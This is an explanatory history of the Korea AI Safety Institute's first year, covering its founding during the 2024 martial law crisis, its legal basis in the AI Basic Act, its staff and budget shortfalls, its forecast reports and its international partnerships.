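# The Korea AI Safety Institute's first year of operations, 2025

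## The founding of the institute and the martial law crisis, 2024

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) tests artificial intelligence models and studies the risks of AI. English-language Korean media often call it the "AI Safety Research Institute". It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT oversees it. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district just south of Seoul. Six days later, President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had promised the institute, declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and on 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI whose Article 12 gives the institute its legal basis.

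### Why governments founded safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public or government-backed body that researches AI safety, tests AI models and writes guidance on making them safer. The tests, called safety evaluations, check for dangerous abilities, harmful answers and safeguards that fail.

Britain, the United States and Japan set up early AI safety institutes after the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea sent a delegation and was named host of the next, smaller summit, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). The following summer, SPRi, a Korean government think tank, explained the motives for the foreign institutes in a survey of them, *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024). Generative AI gave inaccurate answers, and its makers could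 not fully explain how it reached them. People were already using it for deepfakes (convincing synthetic images, video or audio of real people) and for cyberattacks. Some experts feared that a later, far more intelligent system would escape human control altogether. The British, American and Japanese governments agreed to work together on technical standards and a framework for testing advanced models, and to exchange information and staff.

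### From the Seoul summit to the opening

Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the second meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, by video link on 21 May 2024. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) said that South Korea would launch its own institute and that it would "function as a node of the global network". This was his first public mention of the plan. An official in the presidential office told The Asia Business Daily (*Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*) that the government was still discussing where to put the institute, how to set it up and how to pay for it. The same official traced the idea to an April 2024 initiative whose nine tasks, including AI safety, were meant to lift South Korea into the world's top three AI countries, so the institute had an industrial purpose as well as a protective one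 from the start.

Within two days of the speech, the press was quoting Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, as saying that the institute would open at ETRI (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). Placing it there meant the government didn't have to found a new agency, but it also tied the institute to the staffing of an existing laboratory.

At the same summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). They listed steps their institutes might take together: sharing information about what models can do and where they fail, monitoring safety incidents, and building evaluations and data sets. They also declared an ambition to form a network, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International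 Network of AI Safety Institutes, chaired by the United States. *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship* (Kim, 2025), a set of slides by the Korean institute's director, lists the ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The list includes Kenya, which was not a party to the Seoul statement, but omits Germany and Italy, which were.

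The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, took office on 12 November 2024 for a three-year term ending on 11 November 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). Kim was a professor of information security with three computer science degrees from Seoul National University, and had made a career in security and digital ethics. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* credits Kim with introducing the "Seoul PACT" (publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency), which it calls Korea's first declaration of AI ethics. Kim had also served as a government-appointed expert in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum under the OECD, and had helped draft the AI Basic Act, which would define the institute's tasks.

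### Three sections and a consortium

Under the director, the institute has three working sections and a small support section, according to *Organization*, an undated page on Korea AISI's website. The policy and international section studies AI safety policy, deals with foreign institutes, follows trends abroad and responds to AI risks in national security. The framework section identifies and classifies risks, develops the method for testing models, runs the tests and builds the infrastructure they need. The research section plans and carries out more fundamental work on AI safety.

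The science ministry placed a consortium around this core. At the opening ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, according to a ministry figure cited in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The signatories included the technology firms Naver, KT and Kakao, Seoul National University, Korea University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Korea AISI's *Collaboration* describes a plan for small groups of members to work on specific projects. Their findings would go to the government as technical and policy advice and to the international network as a Korean contribution, and the government would give the consortium policy direction in return.

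This was a cheap way for an institute with a handful of staff to gain expertise. It also had a drawback that is not mentioned in the founding documents. Naver, KT and Kakao develop AI models themselves, so the institute might have to test the products of some of its closest partners.

At the ceremony, Kim, the new director, said that the institute would support Korean AI companies by reducing risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". Kim then told reporters about talks with European officials in San Francisco the week before on ways for Korean firms to win regulatory exemptions when they enter the European market, The Korea Times reported. Kim also hoped that the National Assembly would pass the AI Basic Act and that the law would prove compatible with the European Union's AI Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural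 Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

In one of the first projects, South Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI answers the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings. In another, the institute would run evaluations related to deepfakes, for which the government had already set aside money in the 2025 budget. South Korea had also promised to sign memorandums with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan.

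The institute opened with only eight people to carry out these plans, and all were on secondment from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to The Asia Business Daily, which put the British institute's staff at about 130. Pay made the gap harder to close, as British salaries reportedly reached 200 million won a year (roughly 140,000 US dollars at the time). The newspaper listed the staff shortage among the limitations of placing the institute inside ETRI.

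### Martial law and the AI Basic Act

Yoon announced martial law on television late on 3 December. Town writes in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* that the broadcast was so unexpected that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, took it for an AI-generated fake, and that the governor of the central bank reacted similarly. Lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. On 14 December they impeached Yoon, suspending his powers until the Constitutional Court could rule.

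The institute had lost its sponsor after 17 days of operation, while the bill that would give it a legal basis was still halfway through the same parliament.

Lawmakers had first proposed an AI law in July 2020, and an earlier version of that bill failed in the previous Assembly. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* that the earlier version followed a principle of permitting first and regulating later, which became hard to defend as worries about generative AI and deepfakes grew. Members of the Assembly elected in 2024 filed 19 bills. Twelve came from the opposition, five from Yoon's ruling party, and two from members of both sides together, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that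 the Assembly's science committee merged all 19 and approved the result unanimously on 26 November. This was the day before the institute opened and a week before martial law.

The parties had reached their agreement on AI before the crisis began, so the votes that followed showed whether it would hold during the crisis.

The bill came before the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, three days after the impeachment. Members of both parties wanted it enacted quickly, but some raised objections, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Kim Yong-min of the opposition Democratic Party attacked a clause that exempts AI for defence and national security, with the details left to presidential decree. Kim said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "recent insurrection" and asked whether the state might use AI in this way. The new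 science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that separate legislation could cover defence. Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party objected to the science ministry's power to investigate companies, which the merged bill had added. A culture ministry official asked for a duty to disclose lists of training data, which a Democratic Party member rejected outright. The committee passed the bill the same morning. None of the reported objections concerned the institute.

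On 26 December the full Assembly passed the Act with 260 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions (The Asia Business Daily, *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*). It went to the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, on 10 January 2025. Choi had 15 days to promulgate or veto it, and Min saw no reason to expect a veto of a law that every party supported. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) gives 21 January 2025 as the date of promulgation. The Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

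The vote of 260 to one, less than two weeks after an impeachment, is strong evidence that neither main party wanted a fight over AI policy. It is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the institute, which took up one article of a statute, much of which concerned research funding, data centres, start-ups and skilled workers. The authorship of the bills probably helped the institute. Yoon had promised it, but the law behind it drew more on opposition bills than on those of his own party, so a new government would have had little reason to treat the institute as a relic of the old one.

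The Act also had broader support inside the Assembly than outside it. APC (2025), a report from a network of civil-society groups, describes the Act as focused on industrial development and lists critics' objections. The Act prohibits no AI systems outright, and critics say it regulates "high-impact" AI (systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights) too narrowly, penalises violations lightly, and offers little remedy to the people affected. They also object to the defence exemption that had troubled Kim Yong-min.

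### What Article 12 provides

The first paragraph of Article 12, which Kim quotes in Korean, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. It also defines "AI safety" broadly, as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from the risks of AI and society keeps a basis for trusting the technology. Kim lists three sources of risk alongside this definition: defective AI, misuse of AI, and effects on society as a whole.

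Under that paragraph, the minister "may" operate the institute but has no duty to. This made little difference to Korea AISI at first, because it was already open when the Act passed. But inclusion in the Act did not guarantee that a body would exist. Article 11 provides for an AI Policy Center, which the government had still not set up by July 2026, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026).

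The second paragraph, in Kim's quotation, assigns the institute six tasks:

1. defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
2. research on AI safety policy;
3. research on criteria and methods for safety evaluation;
4. research on AI safety technology and standards;
5. international exchange and cooperation;
6. support for making AI systems safe under Article 32.

Four of the institute's six tasks are research or analysis. The third, which is closest to its best-known work, concerns how to evaluate models and does not mention a power to evaluate any particular one. The sixth refers to the duties of companies that run very large AI systems. According to Shin & Kim, Article 32 requires these companies to identify, assess and reduce risks over a system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and managing those risks, and submit the results to the science minister. The institute helps with these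 duties. If the ministry suspects a violation, its officials investigate under Article 40, and the maximum fine for breaking the Act is 30 million won.

Kim's promise of a body that does not regulate therefore matches the law closely. None of the six tasks entitles the institute to demand a model from a developer, see it before release or delay its launch. Under the Act as the Assembly passed it, the institute would need a developer's consent for any test that required more access than the public has. Some critics wanted a wider mandate. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, proposed amending Article 12 so that the institute could work on AI systems after deployment. It also proposed that Article 32 stop using the amount of computing power spent on training as its trigger, on the ground that this is a poor guide to risk.

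## The first half of 2025: staff, money and a change of president

Kim explained the institute's plans for the year in an interview on 9 January 2025, published in English by The Asia Business Daily as *AI Safety Research Director*. The first task was a "risk management system", a tool for finding and analysing hidden risks in AI and working out how to reduce them. The institute would start on it that year with Naver, Kakao and LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory. Kim said the institute was involving companies because even they did not fully understand the dangers in their products.

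Kim gave two examples of such dangers. Someone with no hacking skills could use an AI service to write malware, and a chatbot whose cultural biases changed with the language of the question could set off a dispute between countries. The newspaper added ratings from SaferAI, a French non-profit that had graded six AI companies on risk management. Anthropic came first with 2.22 points out of five, followed by OpenAI with 1.61.

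By the autumn the institute had drawn up a "Korean AI risk map", which looks like the first piece of this system. The map builds on a risk database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Kim's slides, one half of the map deals with causes and prevention. It covers the stage at which a risk arises (design, development, deployment or use) and who or what causes it, which may be an ordinary user, a malicious one or an AI acting on its own. The other half deals with consequences and response, and covers what is harmed, such as the economy, people's health or national defence. The map also has a place for the ministry in charge. As the slides present it, the map sorts risks but doesn't measure how likely or serious they are.

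Kim was also working on follow-up measures for the AI Basic Act. These required criteria for two of the law's terms, "advanced" and "high-impact" AI, and guidelines for companies. Kim offered to act as a "Sherpa", helping Korean firms overcome barriers to foreign markets. The slides later used "AI Sherpa Institute" as a second name for the institute.

The interview took place eleven days before Donald Trump, who had promised deregulation, returned to the White House. Kim predicted that the United States might still strengthen AI safety measures where they served an America-first strategy. That prediction has held up fairly well. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it kept testing models. ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the center examined a model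 from the Chinese company Z.ai for biological risks, weak safeguards and help with cyberattacks. Safety testing of a Chinese competitor's model is consistent with Kim's reasoning.

### Paris, Singapore and Seoul

Kim was preparing for the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Seoul summit, and wanted South Korea to show there how it would combine innovation with inclusiveness. He also expected the European Union to announce practical guidelines for companies that had to comply with its AI law.

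The summit took place on 10 and 11 February, but the English version of the interview dates it to 10 and 11 June, although the subheading places it "next month". The article also calls the Korean institute the first in the world and then lists several that opened before it. The "first" claim is probably a mistranslation of a remark about the British institute, since the same sentence is about Britain's 2023 summit.

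The science minister represented South Korea in Paris, as Kim Seong-beom (2025), a professor at Korea University, mentioned in a short essay on AI's risks. It is unclear whether the institute's director also went.

In April the institute was represented at a conference on AI safety research in Singapore. SCAI's *Taewhi LEE* (2025) lists Taewhi Lee, the institute's lead researcher on the safety framework, as a contributor. Lee has a doctorate in computer science from Seoul National University, and his stated research interests are large-scale data processing and ways of answering database queries approximately. The institute therefore appears to have filled at least one senior technical post with a specialist from a neighbouring field. On 29 May, five days before the presidential election, the institute took part in a debate at the Korean Academy of Science and Technology.

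### Staff, money and computers

In October 2024 the government planned to open the institute with ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other bodies, and to hire about 20 more people from 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute opened with eight people. It then aimed for 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Its staff numbers at the end of 2025 and its budget for that year are unclear.

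Firmer figures come from data that Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, obtained from the ministry and the institute in September 2026. Almost two years after the institute opened, its evaluation office had seven people, ZDNet Korea reported. One dealt with law and standards, so only six did the institute's best-known work, testing models for hacking ability, dangerous biological information and safeguards that users can get around. The figures cover only that office, so they do not show whether the institute as a whole had reached 30 people.

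The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, or about 6 million US dollars. In October 2025, Kim said in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) that the institute would use "sharply increased funding in 2026" to expand its testing capacity. If the increase came as Kim expected, the institute spent much less than 8.9 billion won in its first full year.

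The increase came as the government was spending more on AI of every kind. Its funding for AI research and development was to rise by 106.1 per cent in 2026, to 2.3 trillion won, according to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025). The Cabinet's budget plan of 29 August 2025 set aside 10.1 trillion won for AI as a whole, The Asia Business Daily reported. The institute would receive less than 0.1 per cent of that. Its larger budget is therefore weak evidence that safety had become a higher priority.

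The imbalance remained a year later. For 2027 the government planned to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust, against more than 6 trillion on performance and infrastructure, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, a ruling-party lawmaker asked whether the science ministry was pressing only the accelerator on AI. The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December.

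Computing power is the other constraint. The institute had five servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, and it rented two of the five from a commercial cloud provider. Lee's office argued that this was too little to properly test models with trillions of parameters or models running without safeguards. The need is also growing. Kim told ZDNet Korea, in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), that testers can no longer judge an AI agent by its answers alone and have to watch it use tools and finish a task in a simulated environment. Such tests cost more because they take longer and testers have to repeat them.

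Lee's office compared the institute with its counterparts abroad. The table gives the figures as ZDNet Korea reported them, with the British staff numbers taken from the British institute's published information.

| Country | Staff | Computing | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 5 GPU servers, including 2 on rental | 8.9 billion |
| Britain | about 200 in all, more than 100 of them technical | priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion | about 121.6 billion |
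| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | no figure | about 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 and about 200 in the long term | no figure | more than 80 billion, after a supplementary budget |

The figures in the staff column are not directly comparable. The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) presents Britain's 200 staff and Korea's six as evaluators, but the British figure includes everyone at the institute. It would be fairer to compare Britain's more than 100 technical staff with Korea's six. The American and Japanese totals may also include people who do not test models.

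Even so, the gap is very large, and Britain's lead is growing. Its institute had about 130 staff in November 2024 and has since added more than twice as many people as the Korean institute hopes to employ in total. The United States is much closer in funding, with a budget about two and a half times South Korea's.

### The dispute over independence from ETRI

Lee Jeong-heon blamed the institute's position inside ETRI. In Lee's view, a unit of a larger laboratory can neither recruit enough specialists nor evaluate models independently. Lee wanted the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its appointments.

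These are two separate complaints, and the one about hiring is better supported. ETRI controls recruitment, and Korea AISI's *AISI Career* page sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. Evaluators are in short supply, and the gap between Korean and British pay was already a concern when the institute opened. If ETRI's pay scales and hiring rounds are keeping specialists away, giving the institute its own powers over money and appointments would help.

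The institute's placement in ETRI did not, however, prevent it from recruiting a director from outside. In June 2024 the government had just relaxed its rules for public research institutes, and The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* described this as opening a path to recruiting talent. Bang Seung-chan, ETRI's president, hinted at the time that the new director might be Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at Naver's cloud company. The job went to Kim, who also came from outside ETRI. Still, attracting one director is easier than attracting 20 engineers whom private companies also want.

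The specialists may also be scarce whether or not the institute is independent. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the Korean firm Thinkforbl, told ZDNet Korea that the country has training programmes for AI, semiconductors and security but none for people who check whether AI is reliable. Park's company sells such training, so it has an interest in this claim. If Park is right, though, an independent institute would compete for the same few people, and changing the law would help it little in the short run.

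In ZDNet Korea's account, Lee based the complaint about independent judgement on the institute's structure alone and cited no case in which ETRI had changed, delayed or suppressed a test. A conflict of interest is easy to imagine, because ETRI's list of departments places the institute alongside two laboratories that do their own AI research. The science ministry, which also oversees the institute, has a conflict too, because it promotes the Korean AI industry. Moving the institute out of ETRI while leaving it dependent on the ministry would have removed only the smaller conflict. Much would therefore depend on who approved the new budget and appointed the director, which Lee's proposal, as reported, leaves open.

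Kim told ZDNet Korea in September 2026 that Britain led the world in evaluation and that South Korea was building its capacity to catch up. He also called the safety institutes objective national bodies and said their tests would matter more as governments decided whether to control particular models. He did not directly answer the argument about ETRI in those remarks.

In the November 2026 interview, Kim addressed the question of resources more directly. He said the institute could not do every safety evaluation itself because testing whether AI helps people with dangerous chemicals requires different experts from testing whether it has addictive effects on teenagers. He wanted private firms to specialise in particular fields while the institute helped them reach an international standard. He had also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies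 could share equipment and tools.

Kim's plan would let the institute stay fairly small, while Lee's would give it the means to grow. The two could be combined, but neither would secure access to companies' models. Kim said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test their models, so it would have to gain access through diplomacy and new rules. Without that access, more evaluators and servers would be of limited use.

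### The change of president and its effect

The institute did its early hiring and planning while acting presidents ran the country. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party on 3 June. Lee's administration took office the next day and, like Yoon's, aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Choi, Ko and colleagues in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), however, describes a change from Yoon's policies on AI, basic research and the training of skilled workers.

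Nearly six months of this might well have slowed a new public body down, but none of the accounts of the institute's staff, budget or plans described above mentions such an effect. How strongly this suggests that there was no slowdown differs between leadership, hiring and money.

Kim's three-year term as director began before martial law, and he still held the post in November 2026. The institute therefore did not have to find a new head while the country had no elected president.

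Hiring is harder to judge because the institute was already short of its planned staff before the crisis began. Knowing whether it reached 18 staff in January 2025 would settle the matter, but that information is missing.

For a rough comparison, five state agencies that carry out national AI policy hired 133 regular staff in 2021, 78 in 2024 and 75 in 2025, according to Bizhankook. The decline began well before martial law, and hiring fell only slightly in 2025, so there is no sign of a general hiring freeze. But ETRI is not one of the five, and their combined total could easily hide a delay of a few months at one small institute.

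The expected increase in funding for 2026 suggests that the institute did not suffer lasting financial harm. It doesn't rule out a late or reduced payment in the spring of 2025, and there is no way to check without the 2025 budget.

The clearest delay in these months was at the science ministry, which had promised a draft of the decree that fills in the details of the AI Basic Act by the end of June 2025 but did not release one until 8 September. Seungmin Helen Lee reports these dates but gives no reason for the delay. Kim had been working on this law in January. The deadline fell less than four weeks after the new president took office, so the change of government is a plausible cause. The work was also difficult, since companies wanted more time to prepare and even the September draft left the meaning of "high-impact" AI unclear.

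## The second half of 2025: reports, workshops and partners

On 18 August 2025, while companies were still waiting for the draft decree, the institute announced the first issue of a quarterly *AI Safety Forecast Report*. It uses three months of news coverage to predict where AI safety policy might be heading. The same four researchers in the policy section wrote the first issue and the second, dated November 2025.

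### How the forecast reports work

Staff with doctorates choose the news articles they consider most important, then extract keywords and link them to one another. For the first issue, they chose 98 articles from May to July 2025, according to Korea AISI's *K-AISI, AI 안전 글로벌 전환점 분석* (2025). Neither issue explains what counts as a link. Researchers doing similar studies usually link two words that appear in the same article, and give the link more weight the more articles the words share.

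The team ranks the keywords by three measures of centrality, or importance within the network. The simplest is weighted degree, the total weight of a word's links. If "risk" appears with "law" in three articles and with "test" in two, and has no other links, it scores five.

Eigenvector centrality also depends on which words the links lead to. Each word's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and the top word gets a score of 1. If "standard" and "toy" have one link each, of equal weight, but "standard" is linked to "risk" and "toy" to a word that hardly any article uses, "standard" scores higher.

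Betweenness centrality measures how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. Suppose "EU" and "law" are neighbours, "drone" and "missile" are neighbours, and "security" has links to all four. The shortest path from "EU" or "law" to "drone" or "missile" always runs through "security", which therefore scores four, one for each pair.

In *AI Safety Forecast Report* (2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues assign each measure a different time scale or role. They treat words with a high weighted degree as having an immediate impact, words with high eigenvector centrality as hubs that will shape the medium term, and words with high betweenness as "strategic connectors" between separate debates. All three measures describe past coverage, so these readings are the team's own interpretation.

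A group of experts turns the ranking into a forecast by sorting the leading words into three clusters (policy and governance, industry and technology, geopolitics and security) and writing a scenario around each. The experts assume "structural stability", an idea from futures studies that they take to mean highly central words will probably stay influential for a while despite short-term swings.

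### From August to November

The November issue of *AI Safety Forecast Report*, by Jang, Choi and colleagues, was based on articles published between August and October. It used more articles than before but had fewer keywords and links. In the table, "AISI" stands for AI safety institutes in general and "LLM" for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 |
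|---|---|---|
| Articles | 98 | 125 |
| Keywords | 249 | 232 |
| Links | 970 | 849 |
| Highest weighted degree | risk, UK and AISI (68 each), act (56), LLM (44) | US (60), risk (44), Anthropic (40), then regulation, safety, GPT and AISI (32 each) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | risk (1), AISI (0.91), UK (0.76), act (0.71) | framework (1), test (0.999), risk (0.87), US (0.71) |
| Highest betweenness | risk (6,520), UK (4,530), act (4,354), AISI (4,186) | US (9,506), regulation (5,454), framework (4,189), risk (3,128) |

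The United States rose from eighth to first place in weighted degree in three months, while Britain fell from joint first to twelfth. Jang and colleagues attribute the American rise to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the growing role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the leadership of American AI companies.

The scenarios changed much less. In the first August scenario, governments make the rules through laws such as the EU's AI Act, with technical standards and tests before release. This improves coordination but could slow innovation. In the second, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop tests that become the international standard in practice, which is faster but weakens public oversight. In the third, the United States and China each certify AI systems and refuse to recognise each other's certificates, and countries share less information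 about risks and accidents.

The third scenario would be awkward for the institute. Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that he wanted other countries to accept the results of safety tests done in South Korea, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every market.

All three scenarios appeared again in November, with more about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) summarises the third issue, which repeated the scenarios almost unchanged, although "regulation" had replaced "US" as the word with the highest weighted degree. The top word changed with every issue while the scenarios barely changed, so the rankings can't have influenced them much. The three clusters probably had more influence, since almost any selection of AI policy news would include something about governments, companies and great-power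 rivalry.

The August issue mentions an assessment of how likely each scenario is but gives no probabilities. The scenarios also have no dates by which they should come true, so nobody can check later how good the forecasts were.

### What the rankings can show

A year later, when the institute announced the fifth issue in Korea AISI's *다섯 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), it cautioned that the rankings reflect its own interests and the news it monitors, and do not represent the worldwide discussion of AI safety. The top keyword in that issue on all three measures was "AISI". This may be largely because of who chose the articles, since people who work at an AI safety institute are likely to follow news about such institutes.

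The comparison between August and November has the same problem. The United States may have become more central to the debate, or the staff may have chosen more American stories. Neither issue lists its articles, so an outsider cannot tell which.

Some of the conclusions are weak even if the selection was fair. Jang and colleagues infer from "framework" ranking first in eigenvector centrality that debate was moving away from narrow tools towards broader systems of governance. But "test", a clear example of a narrow tool, ranked second with 0.999, and a gap of 0.1 per cent is too small to support a claim about the direction of a global debate.

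The choice of keywords also affects the scores. The November list counts Anthropic (40) and its model Claude (24) separately. If the team had merged them, the combined keyword could have scored up to 64, more than the United States, depending on the weight of the link between the two.

The November issue also describes the discussion as becoming more structured and less fragmented. In both issues, however, about 3 per cent of the possible keyword pairs were linked, so by this measure the network was no more tightly connected than before.

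Parts of the November issue's text do not match its tables. The text lists LLM, Anthropic, the United Kingdom and "standard" among the words that ranked high on several measures, but LLM is missing from all three top-20 lists and each of the others appears in only one. All four were among the main words of the August issue, so the list may have been carried over without being checked against the new data.

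The reports are still a useful record of what the institute's policy staff were paying attention to, and they contain some practical proposals, none of which needed network analysis. Both issues recommend common definitions of risk, similar evaluation methods, and cheap testing tools for smaller developers. They also recommend that countries exchange anonymous reports of incidents and of weaknesses found in tests.

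The institute was also preparing a Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. The institute's experts worked on the translation, and members of the consortium added examples from Korean law and technology. The Korean edition came out only in March 2026, after the next edition of the original had appeared, as Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) acknowledges.

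### The risk map and the guidelines

The AI Risk Map took longer than the forecasts. From July 2025, the institute discussed the map's main parts with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In November, a Korean delegation presented progress on the map in Washington and proposed that the two organizations also map the risks AI poses to national security. Minnseok Choi, the institute's assistant director and a co-author of the forecast reports, said he hoped IST's experience in AI security would make the map more systematic and practical.

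On 1 December, IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) announced that the institute would release the map "soon". There is no sign that it has, so the map was still unpublished, and perhaps unfinished, at the end of the institute's first year. Kim's slides had already made public the outline, which is divided into causes and consequences, but an outline is of limited use to a company or ministry that wants to look up a particular risk.

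The institute's contribution to the rules under the AI Basic Act is harder to establish. The law leaves much of the detail to a decree, two notices and five guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the decree implements the legal duties, the notices specify what companies must document and when they must file it, and the non-binding guidelines add methods, checklists and examples.

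The five guidelines cover identifying high-impact AI, the duties of AI businesses, impact assessments, transparency in generative AI, and the safety of advanced AI, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. The ministry published drafts in September 2025. It then revised the decree and took further comments on it until 22 December, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

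None of these accounts names the institute as the author of any guideline. If it helped with one, it was most likely the guideline on advanced AI, because that guideline covers the duties in Article 32, which the institute must support under Article 12, and Kim had been working on criteria for "advanced" AI in January. Baker Botts gives the main threshold for these duties as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or calculations, used in training a system. ITIF wanted to remove this kind of criterion.

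The ministry released the final guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act came into force. It covers how to decide whether a system falls under the Act, who is responsible for the system, and how to carry out the Article 32 duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*. The notice on those duties, which the guideline was meant to explain, was still a draft in August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, asked the ministry to postpone it.

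They faced little immediate pressure, because the ministry planned to put off most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

### From Livermore to San Diego

The institute's main international event of the summer was a workshop on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, held in Livermore, California, from 25 to 28 August. It dealt in particular with how someone might use a language model to prepare a chemical or biological attack. Korea AISI's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력* (2025) records that the US State Department supported the workshop and that the institute took part with two American national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest.

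Participants discussed safety evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and practised red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, shared analyses of current threats.

The institute could not easily have built this expertise by itself. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons among the risks that need to be managed at national level. To test for this, evaluators need to know which answers would really help an attacker, and people with that knowledge tend to work in laboratories like the two at the workshop. The institute's account lists topics but no results, so it isn't clear how much of this knowledge its staff gained.

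The institute announced a second workshop, to be held in South Korea from 10 to 13 November, where the participants would continue these discussions and explore more concrete forms of cooperation. It is unclear whether the workshop took place.

The Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security took place between these two dates. *AI Safety Forum Held* (zzomins), an anonymous blog post written before the event, describes a programme with the heads of the Japanese, Singaporean and European institutes, speakers from Google, Anthropic, Naver and LG, and red-teaming practice on the second day. The post is weak evidence of who attended.

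The agreement with Scale AI is better documented. Scale is an American company that supplies training data to AI developers and evaluates their models. On 28 October, Scale AI (2025) announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute at the forum that day. The two would do joint research and red teaming on advanced models, help develop international safety standards, and work on policy, including the implementation of the AI Basic Act. No official Korean account of the signing has been found, but Scale was a party to it, and Kim had told MLex the week before that he wanted to deepen the partnership.

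Scale's statement doesn't mention a budget, a deadline or which model the partners would test first. It also calls the partnership "long-standing", although the institute was only eleven months old. The policy work poses a possible conflict of interest, because Scale sells evaluation services and would gain if governments adopted standards that suited its methods. But the institute had few evaluators and needed outside technical help.

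Scale could not provide access to other companies' unreleased models. On 29 October, the day after the signing in Seoul, Japan's institute concluded a memorandum directly with Anthropic. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information on how to evaluate models' abilities, limits and risks, which does not promise access either.

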